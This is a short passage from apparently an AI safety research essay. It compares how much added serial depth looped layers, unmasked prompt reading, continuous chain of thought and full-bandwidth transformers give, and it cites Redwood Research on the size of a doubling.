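The objection is also much weaker for some designs than for others. Reading the prompt without a causal mask adds at most an encoder's worth of depth. The depth added by looping depends on the number of loops. Running 60 layers twice makes a network no deeper than an ordinary one with 120 layers, but Redwood Research points out that even a doubling equals years of normal growth in depth. Continuous chain of thought and the full-bandwidth transformer add far more depth. Their published advantages are still modest and come from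 small models, so a developer who avoids them gives up little publicly demonstrated benefit.
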